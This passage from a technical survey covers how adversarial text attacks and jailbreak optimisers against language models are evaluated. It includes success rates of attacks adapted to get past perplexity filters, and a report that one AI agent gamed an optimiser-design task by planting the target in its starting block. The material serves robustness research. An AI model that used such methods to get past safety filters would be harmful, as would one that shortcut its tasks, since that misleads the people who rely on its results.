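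Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of limit as a defence for chat models. Their windowed version split each text into blocks of ten tokens. Each filter stopped almost every text that GCG had produced without regard to perplexity. The whole-text filter also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged about 9%.

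Jain and colleagues then added a perplexity penalty to GCG's loss. At a weight of 0.1, nearly all the resulting texts passed the whole-text filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Heavier penalties made the attack fail. They concluded that the text optimisers of the time could not keep perplexity low and still attack successfully, though they expected an optimiser to manage the equivalent easily for images.

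### A limit from counting word pairs

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, reached a different conclusion with a much simpler language model. Presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, their model only counts how often one token follows another in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and code. The probability of token $w_n$ after token $w_{n-1}$ is

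$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

where $C$ is the number of times that the pair or the single token occurs. If "the" occurs a million times and "cat" follows it 2,000 times, the probability of "cat" after "the" is 0.2%. Boreiko and colleagues add 1 to the count of every pair, so that pairs missing from the data don't get a probability of zero.

They applied the model to a rolling window of 8 tokens. Each window contains seven pairs of adjacent tokens, whose probabilities give its perplexity. To set the threshold, they measured the perplexity of ten million windows of natural text that they had kept out of the counts. A threshold of 38,276 let through 99.9% of these windows and 99.9% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. It rejected all 95 GCG texts used to choose the settings.

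Counting sequences longer than pairs made the filter worse. Most sequences of five or six tokens in ordinary text are too rare to appear in the counts, so natural text starts to look as unusual as gibberish.

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open chat models, using 300 requests that the models should refuse. With the attacks in their original form, the limit stopped nearly all the texts from GCG and from a random search that uses no gradients. The researchers then adapted every attack to the limit. These are the success rates averaged over the ten models:

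| Attack | Without the limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GCG | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| First method designed to be fluent | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Second method designed to be fluent | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Third method designed to be fluent | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Random search and GCG thus lost little and still succeeded more often on average than the fluent methods. GCG's lead over the best fluent method is small and doesn't hold for every model. On the smallest Gemma 2 model, for example, that fluent method succeeded on 50% of requests and GCG on 30%. The gap between random search and GCG also doesn't show whether gradients are useful, because the two attacks use different fixed text around the part they optimise.

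A stricter threshold blocks more attacks. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered it so that only 95% of natural windows passed, random search succeeded only about 25% of the time on a Llama 2 model, compared with about 62% at the usual threshold. But a page of text contains hundreds of windows, so many ordinary pages would probably have at least one that fails.

Even the loose threshold works badly for some languages. It rejected 0.3% of the requests in English, but 37.7% of their French translations and 68.7% of the Finnish ones. It rejected none of the Chinese or Korean translations, but this may reflect how the tokeniser splits those scripts more than how natural the text is, since a script broken into very small pieces produces fewer distinct pairs.

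### Counts or a neural network

Boreiko and colleagues give several reasons for preferring counts to the perplexity of a neural language model. Counts set the same limit whichever chat model an evaluator tests, whereas using a model's own perplexity would give each model a different limit. With counts, anyone can also see which pairs made a text fail and how rare they are. Looking up a count takes almost no computation. Finally, a neural network is open to adversarial examples, so an attack could find text that the network wrongly rates as natural.

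On 50 requests to a Llama 2 model, random search succeeded 62% of the time under both the word-pair limit and a limit based on Llama 2's own perplexity, but it took about 4.5 times as much computation under the perplexity limit. An evaluator with a fixed amount of computation might have stopped too early and wrongly concluded that the neural filter protected the model. Boreiko and colleagues suspect that earlier tests of neural filters went wrong in this way.

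One objection is that the limit is too loose to have much to do with fluency. Llama 2's tokeniser, which the word-pair model uses, has 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would assign any text a perplexity of 32,000, which is below the threshold. Random strings still fail, because most random pairs are far less likely than 1 in 32,000. But a window of eight tokens can pass even when three of its seven pairs are extremely unusual. If those three each have a probability of 1 in 100 million and the other four each have a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is about 37,300, which is still below the threshold.

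Lowering the threshold would not completely fix this, because the model compares only neighbouring tokens. The phrase "The end of the day of the week of the year" makes no sense, but it would pass a much stricter limit because it consists entirely of common pairs.

Boreiko and colleagues report that, on ordinary text, word-pair perplexity rises and falls with Llama 2's perplexity and is usually higher. This would make it a conservative substitute for Llama 2's. But they left out texts optimised against the pair counts alone, for which the two measures are most likely to disagree.

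The perplexity limit therefore works better as a common rule for comparing attacks than as a definition of natural language. It excludes the strangest strings and applies equally to every attack, but testing how a model handles text that people might write requires a stricter standard.

### Texts with low perplexity and poor grammar

Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, provide a direct comparison between perplexity and human judgement. They alter English sentences to make them harder for translation software, because current systems score almost equally well on existing tests. Their search swaps tokens in the manner of GCG while keeping 50 candidates at a time. It minimises

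$$D(t) + 20\, L_{\mathrm{gram}}(t) + 50\, L_{\mathrm{sim}}(t)$$

$D$ comes from a network that predicts translation quality from the English alone, so a lower value means a harder text. $L_{\mathrm{gram}}$ comes from a classifier trained to recognise grammatical sentences, and falls as the classifier becomes more confident that the text is acceptable. $L_{\mathrm{sim}}$ keeps the candidates similar to one another.

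They tried two versions. The one-phase version swaps only whole words, then picks the candidate with the lowest perplexity. The two-phase version may also use word fragments, which often produces nonsense. It then runs a second search of 40 rounds only to lower the perplexity. For comparison, they asked a language model to replace two words in each sentence to make it harder to translate.

Thirteen people rated the English from 1 to 5 for grammar and for how likely it was to appear in real online content. The last column is an automatic score for translation quality, and a lower score means the text was harder to translate.

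| Version | Perplexity | Grammar | Plausibility | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.93 |
| Two words replaced by a language model | 119.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.86 |
| One-phase search | 224.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.86 |
| Two-phase search | 68.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.82 |

The two-phase texts have the same average perplexity as the originals, but people rated their grammar 1.6 points lower. The one-phase texts have more than three times that perplexity, yet people rated them half a point higher than the two-phase texts. With only 25 texts per version, that half-point difference could be chance, but the gap to the originals is too large to be.

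The language model's replacements were much more grammatical than those of either search. Its texts were as hard to translate as the one-phase texts according to the automatic score, but people rated their translations higher, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.5 for the one-phase texts.

A search that minimises perplexity tends to find the texts for which perplexity is misleading. Suppose a neural language model gives a low perplexity to one nonsensical string in 10,000. Someone who checks a hundred strings by hand will probably miss the problem. A run of EPO evaluates 76,800 candidates, so even if it drew them at random it would find about eight such strings, and it would tend to keep them because they score well. Following the perplexity gradient can lead it to many more. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report that their optimiser found low-perplexity texts that look nonsensical to people.

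Even without an optimiser, lower perplexity does not always mean more natural text. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), which compares models that rewrite AI-generated text in a more human style, reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 23.69 for text written by people and 9.03 for the output of one model, Mistral-7B. People vary their wording more than the model does, so an attack that keeps lowering perplexity eventually moves away from human writing. In a handful of generated texts shown in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the lowest perplexities belonged to a repetitive text and a very simple one, and the highest to a well-formed text that used "carrot" unusually, to describe a sound.

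Graham and colleagues report more favourable results. On a subset of their examples, human fluency ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with low log perplexity. This need not contradict Kalikman and colleagues. Perplexity easily separates ordinary sentences from strings of random fragments, so a sample containing both will show a high correlation. The two-phase texts are a much harder test of the measure, because they came from a search that had optimised only perplexity for 40 rounds.

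### Fluent text with a different meaning

Even a perfect measure of fluency would not show whether an edit had preserved the correct answer. Perplexity depends only on the edited text, not on the original. Suppose a language model gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 150, "This film is bad" 250, and the misspelt "This film is goodd" 1,000. A limit of 300 would allow changing "good" to "bad", which reverses the review, but forbid the harmless misspelling.

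The meaning can drift far in Kalikman and colleagues' two-phase search, which turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." This is acceptable for a translation test, since the new sentence only has to be difficult. But it would be useless as an attack on a classifier that sorts news by topic, because the correct topic has changed too.

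The limit on pixel changes avoids this problem because it measures distance from the original image. For text, a perplexity limit could serve only part of that purpose. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* therefore asks people separately whether an altered text keeps its original label and whether it reads naturally. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), which is about judging whether a message arrived with its meaning intact, also recommends perplexity only as a supporting measure.

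Boreiko and colleagues don't need their perplexity limit to include a check on meaning, because their task has no original label to preserve. They count an attack as successful if the chat model's response is harmful and answers the request. Evaluators of a sentiment or topic classifier need a separate check that the meaning is preserved. Many word-substitution attacks use sentence encoders for this, but these let through many swaps that people reject.

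## Testing the attacks themselves

When an attack on a text model fails, either the model is robust on that input or the search missed a text that works. With images, evaluators have good evidence that a PGD attack with restarts rarely misses much. For text, researchers have had to test the attacks separately, either by running them on problems known to have a solution or by comparing many attacks using the same amount of computation.

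Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, needed a way to test the attacks themselves after two of them, GBDA and ARCA, failed on a chat model. Jones and colleagues had developed ARCA, a search that uses averaged gradients, to audit language models.

ARCA stands for autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent. It goes through the positions in turn. At each one, it ranks the whole vocabulary with the averaged gradient, computes the true score of the highest-ranked tokens and keeps the best. Jones and colleagues designed it to search for a prompt and an output together, such as a French prompt that GPT-2 continues in English. An ordinary gradient estimate misleads the search when the output can change too. If the attack considers token $v$ for position $i$ of an output with $n$ tokens, the log probability of the output splits into two parts:

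$$\log p(o_1, \dots, o_{i-1}, v \mid x) + \log p(o_{i+1}, \dots, o_n \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1}, v)$$

The gradient at position $i$ reflects only the second part, the effect of $v$ on later tokens, so it is zero for the last token of the output. ARCA therefore computes the first part exactly for every $v$ in a single forward pass and uses the gradient only for the second. With a fixed target, only the prompt changes, so this correction isn't needed.

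Carlini and colleagues let each attack choose up to 30 tokens, placed before or after an ordinary question. The target was one to three tokens of offensive text. A marker that the attacker could not change followed the user's message. The table shows the success rates.

| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after it | GBDA, tokens before the question | GBDA, tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
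| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA, trained to chat | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna, also trained to avoid harmful output | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna looks robust here, but so does LLaMA if the evaluator tries only the position before the question. A low success rate there could mean either that few solutions exist or that ARCA can't find them.

### Problems with a known answer

To separate the two explanations, Carlini and colleagues built problems that they knew had a solution, following earlier work by Zimmermann and colleagues and by Lucas and colleagues. Each problem for GPT-2 was made as follows:

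1. They took a piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack".
2. They put up to a million different token sequences in front of it and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", this is nearly always "Obama".
3. They kept texts that led to only a few different outputs, and chose the rarest output as the target. For example, if the text in front is "The first name [", GPT-2 will probably follow "Barack" with a closing bracket.
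4. They gave the attack the same text, the target and the same number of free tokens. The attack passed if it found any sequence that produced the target.

The targets appeared for about one sequence in a million, and the attacker controlled 2 to 20 tokens. Carlini and colleagues also made the problem easier by running the attacks with more free tokens than the brute-force search had used.

| Free tokens, compared with the brute-force search | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
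|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% by construction, because it was used to find the answers. The problems are not especially hard. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token sequences, and about 2,500 of them are solutions for a target with a frequency of one in a million. Trying 256,000 random sequences, as many as GCG checks in 500 steps of 512, would find a solution about 23% of the time. An attack that does worse with the same number of trials is getting no benefit from its gradients.

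The pass rate can't be used to estimate how many of the Vicuna targets have solutions, for example by dividing ARCA's 6% success rate by its 11% pass rate to get about half. On GPT-2 itself, ARCA produced the offensive phrases 67% to 84% of the time but passed only 11% to 31% of the tests, because the test targets were chosen to be rare. The tests show that ARCA and GBDA miss solutions, but not how many they missed on Vicuna. Passing the tests wouldn't prove an attack reliable either, since the solutions on a robust model may be much rarer than one in a million.

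Carlini and colleagues had another reason to doubt the text attacks. They used PGD to alter images given to four chat models, with essentially no limit on the change, and the models produced the target text every time. This showed that the language models inside these systems could be steered through a continuous input. It doesn't prove that a text with the same effect exists, because an image can give the model vectors that don't match any token. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed.

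These results predate GCG, which appeared a month later and made Vicuna output most of the test strings exactly. The low figures for Vicuna therefore mostly reflected the limits of early 2023 attacks, and the pass rates for ARCA and GBDA don't apply to GCG.

GCG can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's true robustness. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used GCG to make models output a harmless word they had been trained to avoid. On the hardened models, GCG often needed a longer block and more steps, and sometimes a handmade starting text. It still found solutions, taking an average of 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor. An evaluator who stopped at the default settings would have been more likely to call those models robust.

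### Recovering the exact input

A stricter kind of known-answer test requires the attack to find one particular text. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) ran a small language model with 33 million parameters on random inputs of one to ten tokens and recorded its output. The attack had to recover every input token in the right place. It was given the model's scores for every possible next token in one version of the test, and only 25 tokens of output text in the other.

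| Method | Exact recovery from scores | Exact recovery from text |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |

Skapars and colleagues developed SODA. PEZ optimises free embeddings but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens. Skapars and colleagues tuned every method's settings and gave GCG and ARCA about as much running time as SODA, so the large gap in the first column is informative. The second column is harder to use because different inputs can produce the same text, and an attack that finds an input other than the original counts as a failure.

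SODA is a continuous relaxation much like GBDA's, with a softmax over a table of numbers but no random draws. It shrinks the table towards zero at every step, and occasionally resets the optimiser or starts again from random numbers. It also checks the most heavily weighted real tokens after every step. Without the shrinking, exact recovery fell from 79.5% to 20.0%, and without the resets it fell to 44.2%. A relaxation may therefore do badly in a comparison just because it lacks a few such features.

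Longer inputs were much harder to recover. SODA found every input of up to three tokens but only 13.6% of ten-token inputs. On a model with three billion parameters, it found 99.6% of two-token inputs and none of the ten-token ones. So failing to find a ten-token input is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist.

SODA finds about 90% of four-token inputs within 1,000 steps. Skapars and colleagues write that if it finds nothing in that time, one can be 90% confident that no four-token input produced the output. The success rate alone doesn't justify that confidence, which also depends on how likely such an input was before the search. If the evaluator initially put the probability at 50%, a failed search lowers it to about 9%, but if they put it at 90%, it is still about 47%.

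Similarly, evaluators can judge how much evidence of robustness a failed attack provides if they know the attack's pass rate on test problems about as hard as the real ones. If an attack finds only 11% of solutions, its failure is very weak evidence of robustness.

### Fourteen optimisers with equal computation

Known-answer tests are rare, and most papers on new attacks compare success rates or losses instead. These comparisons often give each attack the same number of steps, which favours attacks whose steps take more computation. Giving each attack the same running time isn't ideal either, because running time depends on the code. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) ran their version of GCG and a popular existing version for 500 steps each. The two reached almost the same average loss, but one took about 60 minutes per run and the other 149.

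Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore limited each run to $3 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, roughly what GCG's original settings need. They rebuilt 14 optimisers in one library and ran them on four chat models with between 8 and 26 billion parameters. Each optimiser searched for a block of 20 tokens that would make the model begin its answer with a given phrase. With 15 target phrases and three random starts per phrase on each model, every optimiser had 180 runs. For each combination of model, phrase and start, they ranked the optimisers from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss reached, then averaged the ranks.

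| Optimiser | How it chooses candidates | Candidates per step | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | 128 | about 3 |
| MAC | Gradient, averaged over recent steps | 256 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers in place of PAL's gradient | 32 | about 5 |

HotFlip performed significantly worse than every other optimiser. It makes the swap that the gradient ranks first and never checks the true loss, so its result is further evidence that the gradient estimate alone is a poor guide. GBDA and PEZ, the two relaxation methods in the comparison, also trailed.

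The 14 attacks didn't include the projected gradient descent of Geisler and colleagues or any other relaxation from 2024 or later. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GBDA with its original learning rate and number of samples, which Guo and colleagues had chosen for text classifiers. The result counts against GBDA and PEZ as published, but it doesn't show that relaxation is a poor approach.

Mean ranks don't show how large the differences were, since an optimiser gets the same rank whether it wins by 0.001 or by 5. Still, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with how often the models actually gave the requested kind of answer. They also repeated the comparison on four embedding models, where the goal was to move a passage's vector towards those of a set of search queries. PAL, MAC and GCG again took the first three places, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with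 the original one.

To decide which gaps could be chance, they used a standard test for mean ranks. Two optimisers differ significantly if their ranks are further apart than

$$\mathrm{CD} = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $k$ is the number of optimisers, $N$ is the number of tasks, and $q$ is a constant, about 3.35 for 14 optimisers at the 5% level. With 180 tasks, this critical difference is 1.48. PAL was just far enough ahead of GCG to pass, while MAC was not.

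The formula treats the 180 tasks as independent, but they share 15 goals. If the three random starts for a goal added no information, there would be only 60 tasks and the critical difference would be about 2.6. The starts surely add some information, so the right figure is between 2.6 and the formula's value. PAL's lead over GCG is therefore less certain than the test implies.

### How much the gradient contributes

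RAL's rank of about 5 is the most surprising result in the table. RAL proposes random swaps, checks their true loss and keeps the best, yet it was not significantly worse than GCG. This suggests that GCG's gradient is nearly useless.

But RAL and GCG differ in more than the gradient. RAL checks 32 candidates per step and GCG checks 512. With the computation GCG needs for 500 steps, RAL can take about 8,000. Many small improvements may lower the loss more than a few carefully chosen ones, and the two leading optimisers also check fewer candidates than GCG. RAL could be making up for poor candidates by taking more steps.

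PAL is a closer comparison for RAL, which is PAL with the gradient replaced by random numbers. PAL was about two ranks ahead, more than the critical difference of 1.48, so the gradient probably helps when the rest of the search is similar. But this isn't a clean test, because PAL checked 128 candidates per step and RAL checked 32. The comparison also didn't include a version of GCG that differed only in using random candidates.

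*May I have your Attention?* (2025) compared gradient-chosen candidates with random ones, using the same starting blocks, 500 steps and 512 candidates per step for both. The gradient-chosen candidates did no better on average across 50 examples, although in single runs either method sometimes did much better than the other.

The gradient can also make a search much faster. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) recovered 20-token inputs from the vectors in one layer of GPT-2. Each position has its own vector, which depends only on the token there and the ones before it, so the search can find the first token and confirm it exactly before moving on to the second. Trying the vocabulary in random order took an average of 3,890 seconds per input. Using the gradient to choose the order took 28 seconds, about 140 times faster. Both methods recovered every token. On two larger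 models, the gradient-based search tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average before finding the right token.

PEZ also used gradients on the GPT-2 task but recovered nothing in more than 6,000 seconds, probably because its problem is set up differently. The successful search has one unknown token at a time and a full vector to match, so the gradient can indicate quite precisely what is missing, while PEZ has to get all 20 tokens right together. Attacking a chat model is similar to PEZ's task, with only the probability of a short phrase to guide the search.

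GCG's check of the true loss also hides differences in the quality of its candidates, which is why GCG worked with the rough predicted gradients of Ciosek and colleagues. Comparing finished attacks is therefore an imprecise way to measure the gradient's value. It does show what evaluators need to know in practice, whether an attack without access to the weights would have found the same failures. RAL came close to doing so for the goals in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison.

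### Optimisers designed by an AI agent

If better attacks are easy to find, an existing attack's failure is weak evidence of robustness. *Claudini* (2026) used an AI agent to design new optimisers, to test how much existing attacks could be improved. The agent, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, started with the code and results of 33 published attacks and a script that scored new ones. It wrote an optimiser, ran it, checked the loss and tried again, for about 100 rounds.

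The task was to make a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, using a block of 15 tokens that the attack could choose freely and $10^{17}$ operations. The agent worked on five such targets and three models in turn: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The researchers then measured the loss on new targets, for the same three models and two new ones.

For comparison, they tuned 25 of the published attacks with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, giving each attack 100 trials on Qwen. The best after tuning was I-GCG, a later version of GCG. The table shows the average loss on the unseen targets. ADC, a 2024 relaxation, starts with dense blends of tokens and makes them sparser during the search.

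| Model | GCG | PGD on relaxed tokens | ADC | I-GCG, tuned | Agent's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 7.12 | 8.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.54 | 6.63 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 6.04 | 4.25 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B (new) | 1.78 | 1.88 | 0.27 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B (new) | 3.55 | 3.64 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 4.44 | 4.47 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

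The paper defines the loss as a sum over the ten target tokens, but the figures look like per-token averages, since guessing evenly among Qwen's 152,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12 per token. If so, GCG's average loss of 4.43 corresponds to a probability of about 1% per target token, and the agent's 1.85 corresponds to a probability of about 16%.

Version 82 also had the lowest loss during development, so the researchers could have picked it without looking at the unseen targets. Its advantage carried over to Llama-3-8B, which the agent had not used. But version 82 did slightly worse than plain GCG on Llama-2-7B, one of the models the agent did use, and much worse than unmodified ADC on Gemma-2-2B.

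Tuning alone lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, so a new attack can appear to beat GCG by a wide margin just because its designers tuned their own settings and left GCG's alone. The tuned attacks were at a disadvantage because Optuna tuned them only on Qwen, while the agent worked on three models. But the agent had overtaken the best tuned attack by its sixth attempt, when it too had worked only on Qwen.

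The agent invented little. It built version 82 by combining two variants of ADC with a published trick for rescaling gradients inside the model, and tuning the result over many rounds. When the researchers gave the agent only GCG to start from, its best loss on Qwen's development targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. Much of the improvement therefore came from published methods that nobody had combined.

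These results strengthen the case for some relaxation methods. PGD on relaxed tokens matched GCG for the same amount of computation, and the agent's best designs were relaxations. GBDA and PEZ did badly again, with average losses of about 11. The regularised relaxation of Chacko and colleagues came second to last among the published attacks, with a loss of 16.48, although it had beaten GCG on five chat models after equal numbers of steps. Its settings may not have suited random tokens, which are a very different target from the start of a chat model's answer.

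Attacks without gradients also did much worse in *Claudini* than in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison. The four in *Claudini* had average losses between 10.5 and 15.7, hardly better than a uniform guess. RAL was not among them, so the two comparisons don't contradict each other. The results may also differ because a natural phrase is easier to reach than ten random tokens. A random search can start from a phrase to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability.

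The random targets come close to a known-answer test. The block is longer than the target, so a text that asks the model to repeat the target should often work. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used this by putting the target into the starting block, and reached a loss of 0.04 on unseen targets for Qwen. The researchers excluded this version because it bypassed the task instead of improving the search. But its result shows that good solutions existed on Qwen, so GCG's loss of 7.62 there was a failure of the search and isn't evidence that the model was robust.

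Held-out tests can miss a shortcut like this one. In a different run, Claude lowered its development loss by lengthening the block, trying many random seeds and starting from earlier solutions, but those gains disappeared on unseen targets. The GPT-5.5 shortcut worked on every target, so finding it required looking at what the optimiser was doing.

### Known answers for edited sentences

All of these tests let the attack fill a free block of tokens. None requires it to start from an existing sentence and preserve the meaning, or limits how many words it may change. The best optimiser for a free block may not be the best for editing a review. GBDA is near the bottom of every comparison here, yet it did well against BERT classifiers. The gradient is also likely to matter less for edited sentences, because an attack restricted to synonyms can try every one-word swap without it.

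Small edit budgets would also make known-answer tests easy to build. With ten synonyms per word and at most two changed words, a 20-word review has 19,200 altered versions. A computer that classifies a thousand sentences a second can test all of them in about 20 seconds. Exhaustive searches like this would give the classifier's exact robust accuracy for that list of synonyms and show whether any input that an attack failed to break could be broken. The genetic algorithm of Morris and colleagues showed that TextFooler's greedy search misses some adversarial examples, and an exhaustive search would show how many both methods miss. People would still have to judge whether the synonyms preserve the correct label, because an exhaustive search also finds every spurious success.
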